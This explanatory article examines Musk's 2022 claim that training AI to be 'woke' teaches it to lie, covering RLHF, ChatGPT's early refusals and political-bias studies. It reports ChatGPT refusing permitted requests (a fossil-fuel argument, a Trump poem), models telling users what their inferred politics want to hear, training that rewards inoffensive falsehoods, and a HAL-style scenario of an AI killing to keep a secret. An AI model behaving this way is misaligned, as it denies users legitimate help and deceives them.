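# Elon Musk's December 2022 tweet that training AI to be "woke" is deadly

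## What Musk wrote on 16 December 2022, and what came before it

On 16 December 2022 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and had owned Twitter since late October, tweeted about "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie", and called that danger "deadly". He was replying to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT sixteen days earlier. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and had since fallen out with it. He claimed that training an AI to be woke amounts to training it to lie, and that the danger in this is deadly. He gave no example or argument for either claim.

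Musk also didn't explain what he meant by "woke". The word once meant alertness to racial injustice, but by 2022 it was mostly a disparaging label for progressive views on race, sex and identity. Musk was already using a stronger phrase, "woke mind virus". In April 2022 he tweeted that it was making Netflix unwatchable, and on 12 December, four days before his reply to Altman, he tweeted that nothing else mattered unless it was defeated. AM 920 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning* quotes a loose definition he gave in 2023: the virus "consists of creating very, very divisive identity politics". This describes a style of politics, so it doesn't help much in deciding which of a chatbot's answers would count as woke.

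### The exchange with Altman

Three articles in the business magazine Fortune differ in how they describe the post that Musk answered. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, Prakash (2023) paraphrases it as a complaint by Altman that users were coaxing racist and sexist replies out of his company's tools and then taking offence at them. A month earlier, in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*, Prakash (2023) had described the same post more vaguely, as one about people's "contradicting uses" of AI. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*, Musk wrote his line when a Twitter user asked Altman whether he could "turn off the woke settings for GPT".

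None of the three articles quotes Altman's post. Their accounts are consistent if Altman posted his complaint, a user replied with the request about settings, and Musk joined in below, but that sequence is a reconstruction, and Fortune is the only source for Altman's part. The meaning of Musk's sentence depends somewhat on whom he was answering. If it was the user, he was taking up the idea that somebody at OpenAI had deliberately put a political setting into the product, but if it was Altman, the sentence sounds more like an objection to cleaning up racist and sexist output.

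Prakash read it in this second way and went further, reporting that Musk was against any filters on ChatGPT's responses. Musk wrote nothing about filters. A filter checks text and blocks it, while training changes what the model produces. A person can object to training a model to say false things without wanting every safeguard removed. Musk's later conduct also suggests that he didn't want every safeguard removed. Mollman reports that in November 2023 he advertised Grok, his new company's chatbot, with a screenshot in which it responded sarcastically to a request for a cocaine recipe and didn't provide one.

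### What ChatGPT was, and how OpenAI trained it

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "an early demo" in his launch thread of 30 November, which the programmer Simon Willison has reprinted. On 5 December Altman tweeted that it had passed a million users. Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News* preserves the post. In tweets that VentureBeat collected in December, he called ChatGPT "incredibly limited", warned people not to rely on it for facts, and said OpenAI had a lot of work to do on "robustness and truthfulness". Altman was therefore openly admitting that ChatGPT said untrue things, which is different from Musk's charge of lying.

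OpenAI trained the model in two phases, pre-training and fine-tuning, and Musk's word "training" covers both. In pre-training, the model adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. After pre-training alone, a model will continue almost any passage, including an insulting one. In fine-tuning, people shape how the model responds. Some write example answers for it to imitate, and others rank several answers to the same question. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. It then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot acquires its refusals, the replies in which it declines to do what the user asked, mostly during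 fine-tuning. A political slant, meaning a systematic lean to one side over many questions, could come from the text, the raters' own tastes or OpenAI's instructions to the raters.

Researchers use "alignment" for the work of making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, including which values it follows. "Safety" is less precise, and in late 2022 people often used it to mean different things. *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* (Bernard, 2023), an essay from early January, distinguishes between preventing disaster from a future superintelligent machine, removing bias that a system inherits from its data, and moderating content as social media companies do. Bernard places Musk among those who worry about superintelligence and suspects, from the way Musk was running Twitter, that Musk had little patience with content moderation. The essay does not discuss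 the tweet of 16 December, but the tweet fits Bernard's description. In it, Musk applied "deadly", the language of people who fear superintelligence, to the work of making a chatbot inoffensive.

### Musk's history with OpenAI

Musk feared AI before he quarrelled with OpenAI. In 2014, as Bernard recounts, he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, partly to spread the technology widely. Musk argued that if everybody had AI, no single person or small group could use it to dominate the rest. He gave the laboratory about $38 million in its early years, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), a report from the trial of his later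 lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said that Tesla was doing more and more AI work of its own, which could create a conflict of interest. A year later Musk added reasons, which Jackson and Kay include in the timeline in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI together*. He said that Tesla and OpenAI were competing for some of the same people and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do", but he did not say what he disagreed with. In March 2023 the news site Semafor published a less flattering account, which Jackson and Kay repeat. According to Semafor, Musk offered to run OpenAI himself, and when the other founders turned him down, he left and took his funding with him.

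In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. Musk's public remarks about OpenAI then became critical. In 2020 he wrote that OpenAI "should be more open" and that he had no control over it and very little insight into it. That September he called it "essentially captured by Microsoft".

*Elon Musk's history with OpenAI* (Mollman, 2022) reports that Musk said in 2020 that his confidence in OpenAI's safety was "not high". But the wording in Bernard is "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high", which refers only to Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, who later left to co-found the rival company Anthropic. Bernard could only speculate about what Musk disliked in Amodei's approach. These complaints were about secrecy, money and safety, not the politics of OpenAI's models.

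This was still true when ChatGPT appeared. "ChatGPT is scary good," Musk tweeted on 3 December 2022. "We are not far from dangerously strong AI." Around the same time, he announced that he had just learned OpenAI had access to Twitter's database for training, and that he had paused it because he wanted to know more about the company's governance and revenue plans. He wrote that OpenAI had started as open-source and nonprofit and was no longer either. Bernard doubted that the pause would hurt OpenAI much, because the data for its existing model was already fixed and training of the next one was rumoured to have begun.

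Musk made one political remark about ChatGPT in those first days. Fortune (2023) reported that he complained the news media were paying the chatbot too little attention because it was "not a far left cause". Within about two weeks he was warning that woke AI was deadly. It is unclear from his tweet of 16 December which of ChatGPT's answers, if any, had changed his mind.

### What people were posting in the first sixteen days

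In early December, users tested what ChatGPT would and would not say and posted the results, which the newsletter item *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* called "an avalanche of tweets". The blog Astral Codex Ten described this as a familiar game in which a company tries to stop its chatbot from ever saying anything offensive and journalists try to trick it into saying it loves racism. If Fortune's paraphrase is right, Altman was complaining about much the same game.

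The best-documented case involved racist and sexist output rather than wokeness. On 4 December, Steven Piantadosi, who heads the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted screenshots of ChatGPT's output in a Twitter thread (spiantado, 2022). In *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, Alba (2022) reported for Bloomberg that one screenshot showed code ChatGPT had written under which only White or Asian men would make good scientists. Another user got song lyrics saying that a woman in a lab coat is probably there to clean the floor. Piantadosi concluded that OpenAI had "not come close to addressing the problem of bias" and had only masked it.

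Altman responded by suggesting that people rate such results "thumbs down" in ChatGPT to help the system improve. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that the company was handing the problem to its users. He wanted "a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals". OpenAI did change ChatGPT's response in the scientist case, so that it replied that race and gender are not an appropriate way to judge whether somebody would be a good scientist.

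Piantadosi had already answered the objection that he had coaxed the results out and then taken offence. In the spiantado thread he wrote that the screenshots showed everything he had typed and that he had not kept trying until something ugly came up, though he also said that when ChatGPT refused he would tell it to try again or adjust his wording. He conceded that not everybody got the same output and that sometimes it was the opposite. Altman may have had this thread in mind when he complained about users at most twelve days later, but Fortune's account does not connect the two. The thread does show that OpenAI was under public pressure to do more of the training that Musk was about to condemn.

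Musk cannot have been reacting to the screenshots that people now tend to remember as proof of left-wing bias, because they came after his tweet. A refusal to argue for fossil fuels dates from 23 December, and the answers about a racial slur and a poem in praise of Donald Trump date from February 2023.

On 5 December the researcher David Rozado reported that he had given ChatGPT online political quizzes, and that its answers matched what one quiz called an "establishment liberal" position. Two days later Rob Lownie, writing for the British opinion site UnHerd (2022), reported Rozado's results and added screenshots of his own. ChatGPT had told him flatly that "trans women are women", and that there was no evidence for an accidental or deliberate release of the Covid-19 virus from a laboratory. In *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason,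 Rozado reported that ChatGPT's answers were left-leaning on all four tests he used: the Pew Research political typology, the Political Compass, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz.

This was better evidence than a lone screenshot, because a quiz has many questions and nobody can pick out the one embarrassing reply. But the results were not very stable. When Lownie at UnHerd tried one of Rozado's items, that freer markets make freer people, ChatGPT's answer moved from "Disagree" to "Strongly disagree" and came with a justification. According to The Decoder, a German technology site, a second round of tests in December led Rozado to think for a while that OpenAI had corrected the lean. A third round in January put ChatGPT clearly on the left.

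On 5 December the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also predicted a political fight over AI, in which pressure to censor it, and the backlash against that pressure, would define the next century. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him with approval in the Marginal Revolution post *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022). Cowen found ChatGPT more "pro-Western" than left-wing, and thought it avoided controversy partly for commercial reasons.

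These critics did not accuse OpenAI of teaching its model to lie, however. Rozado thought the most likely cause was that establishment sources were over-represented in a mass of internet text. Lownie repeated that explanation and did not blame a malevolent developer, and Cowen also thought the bias might come from the data rather than the people who built the system. Musk's phrase "training AI to be woke" suggests that the bias is deliberate. So does the closest parallel from that fortnight, a user's request that Altman turn off the woke settings, since somebody has to choose a setting. Mollman places that request just before the tweet.

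## Why ChatGPT gave the answers in the screenshots

In the seven weeks after his tweet, Musk responded publicly to three screenshots that critics had posted as evidence of left-wing bias in ChatGPT. The critics were Alex Epstein, who writes books defending fossil fuels; a Twitter user who had asked ChatGPT for poems about two presidents; and Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Free Beacon.

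### The three screenshots

Epstein posted his screenshot on 23 December 2022. He had asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness. It replied, "I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against my programming", and added some lines on the damage fossil fuels do to the climate and health. Epstein asked Altman to explain the policy. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk warns there's great danger in training AI to lie* reports that Musk had responded by the next day: "There is great danger in training an AI to lie." This nearly repeats his tweet from the week before, without the word "woke".

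Epstein also posted an answer from some weeks earlier, when ChatGPT had done what he asked. That answer included the false claim that there is no concrete evidence that people are the main cause of climate change. In a reply to Epstein reprinted by the blog Chicago Boyz, Altman called the refusal "unintended" and wrote that OpenAI would need more time and research to get such things right.

On 1 February 2023, a user asked ChatGPT for a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and got a refusal, then asked for the same about Joe Biden and got a poem. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*, a tweet about the exchange drew 29 million views, and Musk responded, "It is a serious concern". Fox reporters tried a similar pair of requests. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports that ChatGPT refused to write the Trump poem because it had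 no political bias, it said, and then wrote one about Biden that began "A leader with a heart of gold".

On 5 February Sibarium asked ChatGPT whether it would be morally acceptable to utter a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb. "It is never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur," ChatGPT replied, and it recommended looking for other solutions. Musk commented "Concerning" the next day (Villarreal, 2023, *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*). ChatGPT did answer the question here, but few people of any politics would accept its answer.

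### From internet text to a refusal

OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which describes a process that can introduce a slant at several points.

Bias can first enter a model during pre-training, when the model absorbs the biases of the text it learns from. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that the training mixture for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was weighted 60% to text crawled from the web, 22% to selected web text, 16% to books and 3% to Wikipedia. If the people who wrote most of that text about a subject lean one way, the most likely continuation of a sentence about it will lean that way too.

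The next stage is fine-tuning, in which human reviewers rate sample answers. OpenAI cannot foresee everything that users will ask, so it gives the reviewers a few categories of guidance rather than a list of correct answers. The guidance ranges from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a model it built before ChatGPT, on 33,000 prompts, with people ranking four to nine answers to each.

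The chatbot then has to generalize from those ratings to requests no reviewer ever saw, which is most likely how the answers in the screenshots arose. People at OpenAI told Semafor that they had noticed a group of refusals that should have been answers, and that the company had never made a rule against discussing Trump or trained the chatbot to avoid him. Semafor suggests that training could have produced such refusals anyway. Reviewers give low ratings to abusive and incendiary text, and much of the internet's text about Trump is abusive. In training, the chatbot can come to associate the low ratings with things that often appear alongside abuse, including his name, and then refuse a harmless request for a poem about him as it would a request for a rant.

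A similar explanation would fit the other two cases, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. If reviewers gave low scores to answers that denied climate change, as Epstein's earlier answer did, the model could have learned to refuse the whole subject. Reviewers presumably also gave low scores to answers that excused racial slurs, and few of their examples probably involved an atomic bomb.

OpenAI wrote that under its guidelines, reviewers were not to favour any political group, and that any biases that still emerged were "bugs, not features".

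### The case for a thumb on the scale

Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had been testing ChatGPT since its launch, didn't believe this. He told Semafor that its disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that someone seemed to "have their thumb on the scale". The writer at Chicago Boyz similarly concluded from the phrase "goes against my programming" that people must have made this change, not just machine learning.

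That phrase is weak evidence, because a language model produces sentences about its own programming the same way it produces any others, and they can be wrong. Stock disclaimers don't prove much either, because reviewers who consistently prefer cautious wording will teach a model to repeat it. Developers do sometimes add fixed filters, so Zubatov's suspicion was reasonable, but a fixed filter against arguments for fossil fuels should have blocked everyone who asked for them. The Chicago Boyz writer entered Epstein's exact prompt a couple of days after him and got a decent essay on the benefits of fossil fuels. Chicago Boyz's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels* describes a later attempt in which the same prompt produced a refusal.

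OpenAI's written instructions to its reviewers also contradicted the ban that ChatGPT attributed to its programming. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules* reprints the part of the reviewers' guidelines that OpenAI published with its post. Reviewers were to favour answers that complied with a request to argue for something, unless the argument was inflammatory or dangerous, by which OpenAI meant promoting things like genocide, slavery or terrorism. For example, if a user wanted "an argument for using more fossil fuels", ChatGPT "should comply and provide this argument without qualifiers".

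The document containing that line is dated July 2022, months before Epstein's complaint. But Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December, after the launch, without saying which lines were new. The example is so close to Epstein's prompt that OpenAI may well have added it because of him. If it did, the line is not evidence of the guidance reviewers had when they rated the answers behind the refusal.

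In either case, the instruction had not taken full effect by February. Fox Business was still getting a refusal at the start of the month. The day after OpenAI's post, the writer Tim Boucher asked ChatGPT for an argument for more fossil fuels. He got one, but with a disclaimer in front and a paragraph on pollution and climate change at the end (Boucher, 2023, *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*). A change to the guidelines affects the model only after reviewers produce new ratings and OpenAI trains on them.

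A better version of the critics' argument doesn't depend on a secret rule. OpenAI chose the reviewers, wrote their guidance and decided what counted as inflammatory, so the preferences of a fairly narrow group could bias the model without anyone intending it. Altman more or less conceded this. In a podcast that Brookings quotes, he said he was most nervous about the bias of the human raters, and he answered "One hundred percent" when the interviewer asked whether a company's employees could affect a system's bias. OpenAI's post also listed the make-up of its reviewers as a possible source of bias.

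The evidence suggests that the Trump poem and the fossil-fuel refusal were more likely accidents of training than the result of a policy. But most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and an accident in training can still give a model a real political slant.

### What one screenshot can prove

ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so one person can get a refusal where another gets an answer. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests for a poem about a politician, whoever the politician is. If a user asks for a poem about Trump and then one about Biden, the chance that the model refuses the first and writes the second is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The chance of the reverse is also 21%.

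If 1,000 people try this, about 210 will have a screenshot that seems to prove bias against Trump, and about as many will have one that seems to prove bias against Biden, even though the model has no slant. The public then sees the screenshots that users choose to post and other people share.

Some of the early evidence was about this unstable. The Daily Mail asked ChatGPT to define a woman and got an answer about gender identity, but when Fox tried to reproduce it, ChatGPT defined a woman as "an adult human female". In December, Fox News got a list of ten benefits of fossil fuels from a prompt that ChatGPT later refused. Part of that change could be chance and part could be OpenAI's updates to the model, but the screenshots don't show how much each contributed.

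The poem result was better supported. Fox got the same result within days, and Brookings got it again in mid-April with slightly different wording. If refusals were as random as in the example, both checks would give this result only about 4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21). With any other refusal rate that was the same for both men, the figure would be at most about 6%. So ChatGPT probably did treat Trump and Biden differently that spring, though by early May it would write the Trump poem too. That difference doesn't prove a slant between parties, because Trump may be a special case, for the reason Semafor gave. Testing for a slant would require comparing many politicians from each party.

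The test would also need many repetitions. If a tester makes each request 100 times and the true refusal rate is 30% for both requests, the two refusal counts will differ by 13 or more only about one time in twenty. A result of 60 refusals against 10 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

Brookings tried a small version of this in April 2023. Its researchers gave ChatGPT a statement and, in a separate chat, its opposite, and asked for "Support" or "Not support" each time. They ran every statement three times. ChatGPT consistently supported abortion access as a woman's right, single-payer healthcare, a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes, and it rejected the opposites. But it also rejected both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy. Testing only one of those two statements would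 have suggested a political view that ChatGPT did not consistently express. Three runs is also a small number, since a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it three times in a row in about a third of such tests.

### Questionnaires, and the objection to them

David Rozado's quizzes of December 2022 forced ChatGPT to pick from fixed options. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado acknowledges that such formats do not reflect how people use chatbots and that the tests may be badly calibrated. He now combines four methods, one of which compares a model's free-form text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

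Newer research has made the objection more serious. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models (not including Grok) the Political Compass, a Pew typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions. All six leaned left. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party and added a short opening in which the user, speaking "as a conservative Republican", asked for the model's view. The share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it much less, to 85–93%.

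Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models who was likely to be asking the questions when the prompt gave no identity. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A questionnaire therefore partly measures how a model tailors its answers to the kind of person likely to give it one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left lean, which does appear under the default prompt, is not a fixed property of the model.

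The answers also depend on which questions are asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how 66 models answered a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and questions from real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens on the questionnaire, but with the centre parties on the referendums. The paper suggests that models may endorse progressive principles in the abstract without endorsing the policies once the costs and counterarguments are presented.

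### Tests closer to ordinary use

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an evaluation of its own models. The test has about 500 open-ended questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of OpenAI's models grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than any others, including charged conservative ones.

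OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. But most people ask about recipes, homework or code, so even a badly slanted model would have a low percentage.

A month later, Anthropic, a competitor, published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political viewpoints, and the test scored whether the two answers were equally thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Musk's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude graded the answers, but results were broadly similar when GPT-5 graded them. Claude and Grok ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions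 can make an appreciable difference.

The best evidence on how people perceive the answers comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 prompts on 20 disputed American issues from Reddit posts, and 7,434 Americans rated the models' replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

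| Model's default answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |

Four of the five models lean liberal, and OpenAI's leans furthest. This agrees with an earlier Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers (described in Harrison, 2025). Grok is the exception, but the gap between its liberal and conservative approval is small because liberals liked its answers less than GPT's, while conservatives liked them no better. Its average also hides large leans towards the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action and towards the conservative side on deportation and transgender athletes. When Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4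 write one paragraph for each side, approval was 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, so a model can be balanced without displeasing half its users.

Other comparisons from 2026 also found that Grok differs from other models, though they disagree on how even-handed it is. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and had other models score the replies from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between about +25 and +39. Grok scored −8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that this was not statistically different from zero. The scorers also gave a deliberately balanced text about +15, so the other seven are probably nearer the centre than their scores suggest. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions connected with Sweden's election and found that Grok's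 positions correlated least with those of the other models. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the others averaged +0.83.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison as the Trump and Biden poems, but on a large scale. They gave models matching requests about subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scored whether the tone and helpfulness were the same for both. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. Of the seven leading models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent, with an average score of 67.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%, and Grok 4.3, from the same company as Grok 4.1 Fast, came last with 48.4%. The scores measure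 how evenly a model treats two sides and don't indicate which side it favours.

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a topic, and he counted refusals as results. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to the user's politics. Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users' positions and gave liberal users centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals as well. Grok's average position stayed the same between the two releases, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. Timoneda could not establish the cause, because developers disclose only part of what they do, and outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or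 a filter is responsible.

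## Does "woke" training teach an AI to lie, and is that deadly?

A political slant doesn't make a model's answers lies, and lies about politics don't usually kill anyone. Musk's tweet skips the steps that would connect the three. With those steps restored, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fine-tuning rewards the answers that raters approve of, even when a different answer would be truer.
2. The model learns to say things that its own information suggests are false.
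3. The habit spreads from politically sensitive questions to other matters.
4. A powerful system that has this habit, or that ranks some value above human life, kills people.

In the tweet, Musk only equates being woke with lying and calls the danger deadly. The rest of his argument comes from statements he made over the next three years, which are not all consistent with each other.

### What Musk said later

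In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, Musk said "they're training the AI to lie" and that AI has the potential to destroy civilization, according to Halon (2023), *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*. Halon does not report any connection between the two remarks. Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) notes that the interview included no detailed examples of the lying. According to The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*, when Carlson asked what the danger was, Musk described a superintelligent AI that keeps learning what persuades people and then manipulates public opinion on social media. An AI could do this whether or not it was trained to be "woke".

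Musk gave his clearest account of how lying leads to killing when he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that making an AI politically correct means having it say things it doesn't believe or giving it "axioms that are incompatible", and that this could "make it go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk tells it, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from knowing what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. He had already compared AI to the film in an interview at the Milken Institute, where he said AIs "should not be taught to lie" (Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview*).

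In other remarks, Musk worried about an AI's values. According to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI with the values he blamed for ruining downtown San Francisco could come to believe humanity should go extinct. He was thinking of Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction movement. He didn't explain how an AI would cause extinction, and he still thought a good outcome was the most likely.

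In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and it answered no. The Daily Dot (2024) reported that Musk called this "extremely alarming" because Gemini was going to be at the heart of every Google product. According to a paraphrase by AM 920 The Answer, he added that a very powerful AI could decide that killing all humans is the only certain way to prevent misgendering.

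An AI that lies and an AI with bad priorities are two different dangers. HAL kills because it has to keep a secret. An AI that considered misgendering worse than nuclear war could be honest about it, as Gemini seems to have been. If Musk is right about the second danger, his warning holds even if "woke" training doesn't teach an AI to lie.

### Which of the screenshots show lying

Lying means saying something you believe to be false. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but a workable substitute test is whether a model's answer matches what its internal information supports. By that test, a model that repeats an error common in its training text is untruthful but not dishonest.

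Musk's complaint to Carlson covered more than lying. The Daily Wire quotes him as saying developers also program AI to "comment on some things, not comment on other things". A model that refuses a request makes no claim about the subject, while one that presents only one side's facts can mislead people even if every sentence is true. Both can be serious faults in a product that a billion people consult, but neither is the same as stating a falsehood, and a falsehood is a lie only if the model has information to the contrary.

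Most of the famous screenshots don't show ChatGPT lying by this standard. It refused to argue for fossil fuels. It also wrote a poem praising Biden but refused to write one praising Trump. That is one-sided, but nobody reads a flattering poem as a statement of fact. The explanations it gave for refusing, about its programming and lack of political bias, were probably untrue, but ChatGPT was more likely making them up than hiding something.

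ChatGPT's answer that a racial slur is never acceptable, even to stop an atomic bomb, is a moral judgement. There is no sign that the model concealed a more sensible view. Whether "trans women are women" is true depends on what the speaker means by "women". ChatGPT's flat denial of any evidence for a laboratory release of the Covid-19 virus is a factual claim, and it was too strong because US intelligence agencies were divided on the question. But ChatGPT may only have been repeating the view found in most of its training text.

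The plainest falsehood in Epstein's screenshots, about the cause of climate change, was in the answer where ChatGPT did what he wanted.

The best example for Musk's side came from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 12 December 2022, four days before the tweet, that ChatGPT would not acknowledge that men are taller than women on average. He called its answer an "inoffensive lie". That seems fair, because ChatGPT must have absorbed the fact from an enormous number of texts. A tester could check by asking for the average height of each sex in separate conversations. If ChatGPT gave both figures correctly but still denied the difference when asked directly, its denial would contradict its own information.

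### How approval can cost honesty

In the TIME article *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, Perrigo (2023) argued that Musk was conflating two largely separate issues, language models' tendency to state false things with confidence and AI companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist. A model invents a court case because the invention looks like plausible text, so dropping the training against racism wouldn't prevent it. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher whom Musk had reportedly approached about a new AI company, made a similar distinction. He said the aim was to improve models' reasoning and "factualness", not to build a chatbot with fewer safety features.

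The best reply is that the two efforts share one training signal. Alexander guessed that OpenAI's raters wanted answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive. Usually one answer can be all three. But the reward model might in effect give one point for truth and two for avoiding offence. If it misclassifies the true answer about height as offensive, that answer scores one point and a soothing falsehood scores two. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the falsehood, though nobody at the company wanted it to lie.

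This supports a weaker claim than Musk's, because the same thing happens with goals that have nothing to do with politics. In Alexander's other example, ChatGPT made up an answer to a question it couldn't answer, presumably because raters liked answers that sounded helpful. He expected careless training to push a model in a circle, with penalties for unhelpful answers producing false ones and penalties for false answers producing offensive ones. Törnberg and Schimmel measured models' tendency to tailor political answers to whoever seems to be asking, which may have a similar origin. Raters who preferred rude or right-wing answers to true ones would create the same problem.

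### What happens when the training rewards truth

If training a model to be woke means training it to lie, then training it to be truthful should make it less left-leaning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, and found the opposite.

They studied reward models, which score answers. To measure political slant, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. They counted a reward model as left-leaning if it gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, all leaned left.

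Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models of their own to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: facts about entities from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by other language models. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

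To check for simple explanations, the researchers removed the political material they found in the datasets before training. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also tested whether style was responsible. Words like "not", for example, might be more common in both the false statements and the right-leaning ones. A simple model that uses only short runs of words leaned left on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear pattern on the other three datasets.

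These scores don't show that left-wing views are truer, because many of the paired statements are about what governments ought to do, which facts alone can't settle. Left-leaning statements did best on labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. If the scores measured truth, the right would be correct about the death penalty. More likely, the models had picked up associations in pre-training. If scientific writing and left-leaning positions on climate often appear in similar sources, a model that learns to reward text that sounds like a science textbook will reward those positions too. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth, and that using statements written by a language model could have introduced bias.

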